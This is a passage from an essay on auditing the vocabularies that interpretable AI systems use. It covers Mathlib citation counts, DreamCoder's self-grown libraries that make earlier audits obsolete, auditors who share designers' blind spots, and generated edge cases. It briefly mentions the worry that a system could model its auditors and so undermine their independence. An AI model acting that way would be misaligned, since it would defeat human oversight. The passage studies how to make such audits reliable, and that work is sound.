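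Assigning code lengths to such a library would again raise the problem of frequency and difficulty. The second most cited entry, with 69,580 citations, is the fact that everything equals itself. The Chinese remainder theorem, a well-known result about division, isn't among the top 100. If a designer based code lengths on each entry's share of all connections, the fact about equality would get about 7 bits and a theorem with ten citations about 20. Lean uses the fact about equality constantly, but a mathematician would rarely mention it. Li and colleagues conclude that the most central entries reflect technical usefulness more than mathematical depth.

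Lean's website lists abstraction, generality and composability as Mathlib's design principles; the library wasn't meant to measure readability. A mathematician can look up any definition and trace what it relies on, which no one can do with a weight in a neural network. But the comparison with Virgolin's equation shows that human authorship doesn't make a vocabulary auditable as a whole. The vocabulary's size and number of hidden connections matter more.

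### Library learning makes an audit out of date

Unlike Mathlib, which people extend, a library-learning program adds its own primitives, so it may end up using a different set from the one an auditor approved.

DreamCoder, the program that described the 4 × 4 boards, shows how quickly this change happens. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) also gave it 109 tasks with lists of numbers, from which it built a library of around 20 operations. After six rounds it could sort a list with five function calls, while the same program written in the original primitives takes 32. An auditor who examined only the original primitives would have placed sorting among the longest and supposedly hardest ideas.

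The new version may well be easier for people too, since it amounts to "take the largest number, then the second largest, and so on". Ellis and colleagues describe the 32-call version as cryptic. However, the operation that finds the *n*th largest number is four layers deep in the library, and a reader has to know what it does to understand the short program. The auditor would have to test separately whether people find the new version easier.

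Each new primitive also changes lengths that the auditor has already checked, as *xor* did in the toy language. The system's final primitives depend on the program that does the compressing. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) notes that some programs account for mathematical equivalences, such as *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*, while others don't. The two kinds of program could extract different libraries from the same reports. Good compression also doesn't show that people can read the result. *Leroy* (2024), which extends the technique to languages such as Python, reports only compression tests and leaves readability for later.

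Designers could freeze the library before the audit and give up any later savings, or they could have the system translate its final output back into the primitives the auditor approved. Translation would control what each word means, but readers would get the equivalent of 32 calls instead of five. If the library has to keep growing during use, which Hernandez Cano and colleagues call online library learning, there is never a final version to audit, and each addition needs its own test on readers. Readers also change, since practice can alter which ideas they find simple.

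### Auditors who think like the designers

Suppose a designer has given misleading lengths to ten words, seven of them because of a belief common among engineers, such as the belief that everybody knows what "shear" means. An outsider who catches 80% of mistakes would leave about two. An auditor who is also an engineer would miss all seven of the shared mistakes and catch 80% of the other three, leaving 7.6 on average. A second engineer would reduce this to about 7.1, and adding more engineers would never reduce it below seven.

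This loss of independence is like the one that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, but it can occur even if the system doesn't model its auditors, because the designer and the auditor may have had the same training.

There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with vocabularies. The nearest comes from the preferences that Lumadjeng and colleagues recorded. The 14 respondents from finance and risk chose the directional rule in 57% of cases and the scorecard or tally in 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% and the scorecard or tally in 72%. A team of AI researchers who built and audited a system for lenders would probably have agreed that scorecards were the most practical form. On the loan data, scorecards were much less accurate than the directional rule, though respondents didn't know this. The groups were small, and they reported preferences, not mistakes.

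Research on readability often recruits readers who resemble the researchers. Virgolin and colleagues emailed departments at their own institutes and posted the survey on Twitter and in a Reddit group for people who like mathematics. They had too few experts and too few beginners to fit a separate equation for each group. The students who tested the tailored formulas all came from computer science and engineering. An auditor who used either set of results to approve a list for bridge inspectors would assume that inspectors read formulas the way these people do.

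Automated auditors can have the same problem. In the experiment by Mayrhuber and colleagues, one copy of Llama 3 8B wrote the explanations and another copy, with different instructions, decoded them. If both copies understood a vague phrase in the same unusual way, the explanation would pass, although people might interpret it differently.

Testing real readers makes the audit less dependent on the auditor's opinions, but the auditor still chooses the questions. Someone who has never thought about ties won't ask which of two equally high masts is the tallest. Random questions may not help much. If five masts have random heights in whole metres from 1 to 100, two or more tie for tallest only about 2.5% of the time, so a test with 20 such questions has a 60% chance of containing no such tie.

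A more reliable method is to have a computer generate cases at the edges of each written definition, where a small change in the facts changes whether the word applies. For *tallest*, these include cases where two masts are equally tall. Readers who expect a single tallest mast will get these cases wrong, even if neither the designer nor the auditor suspected that anyone reads the word that way.
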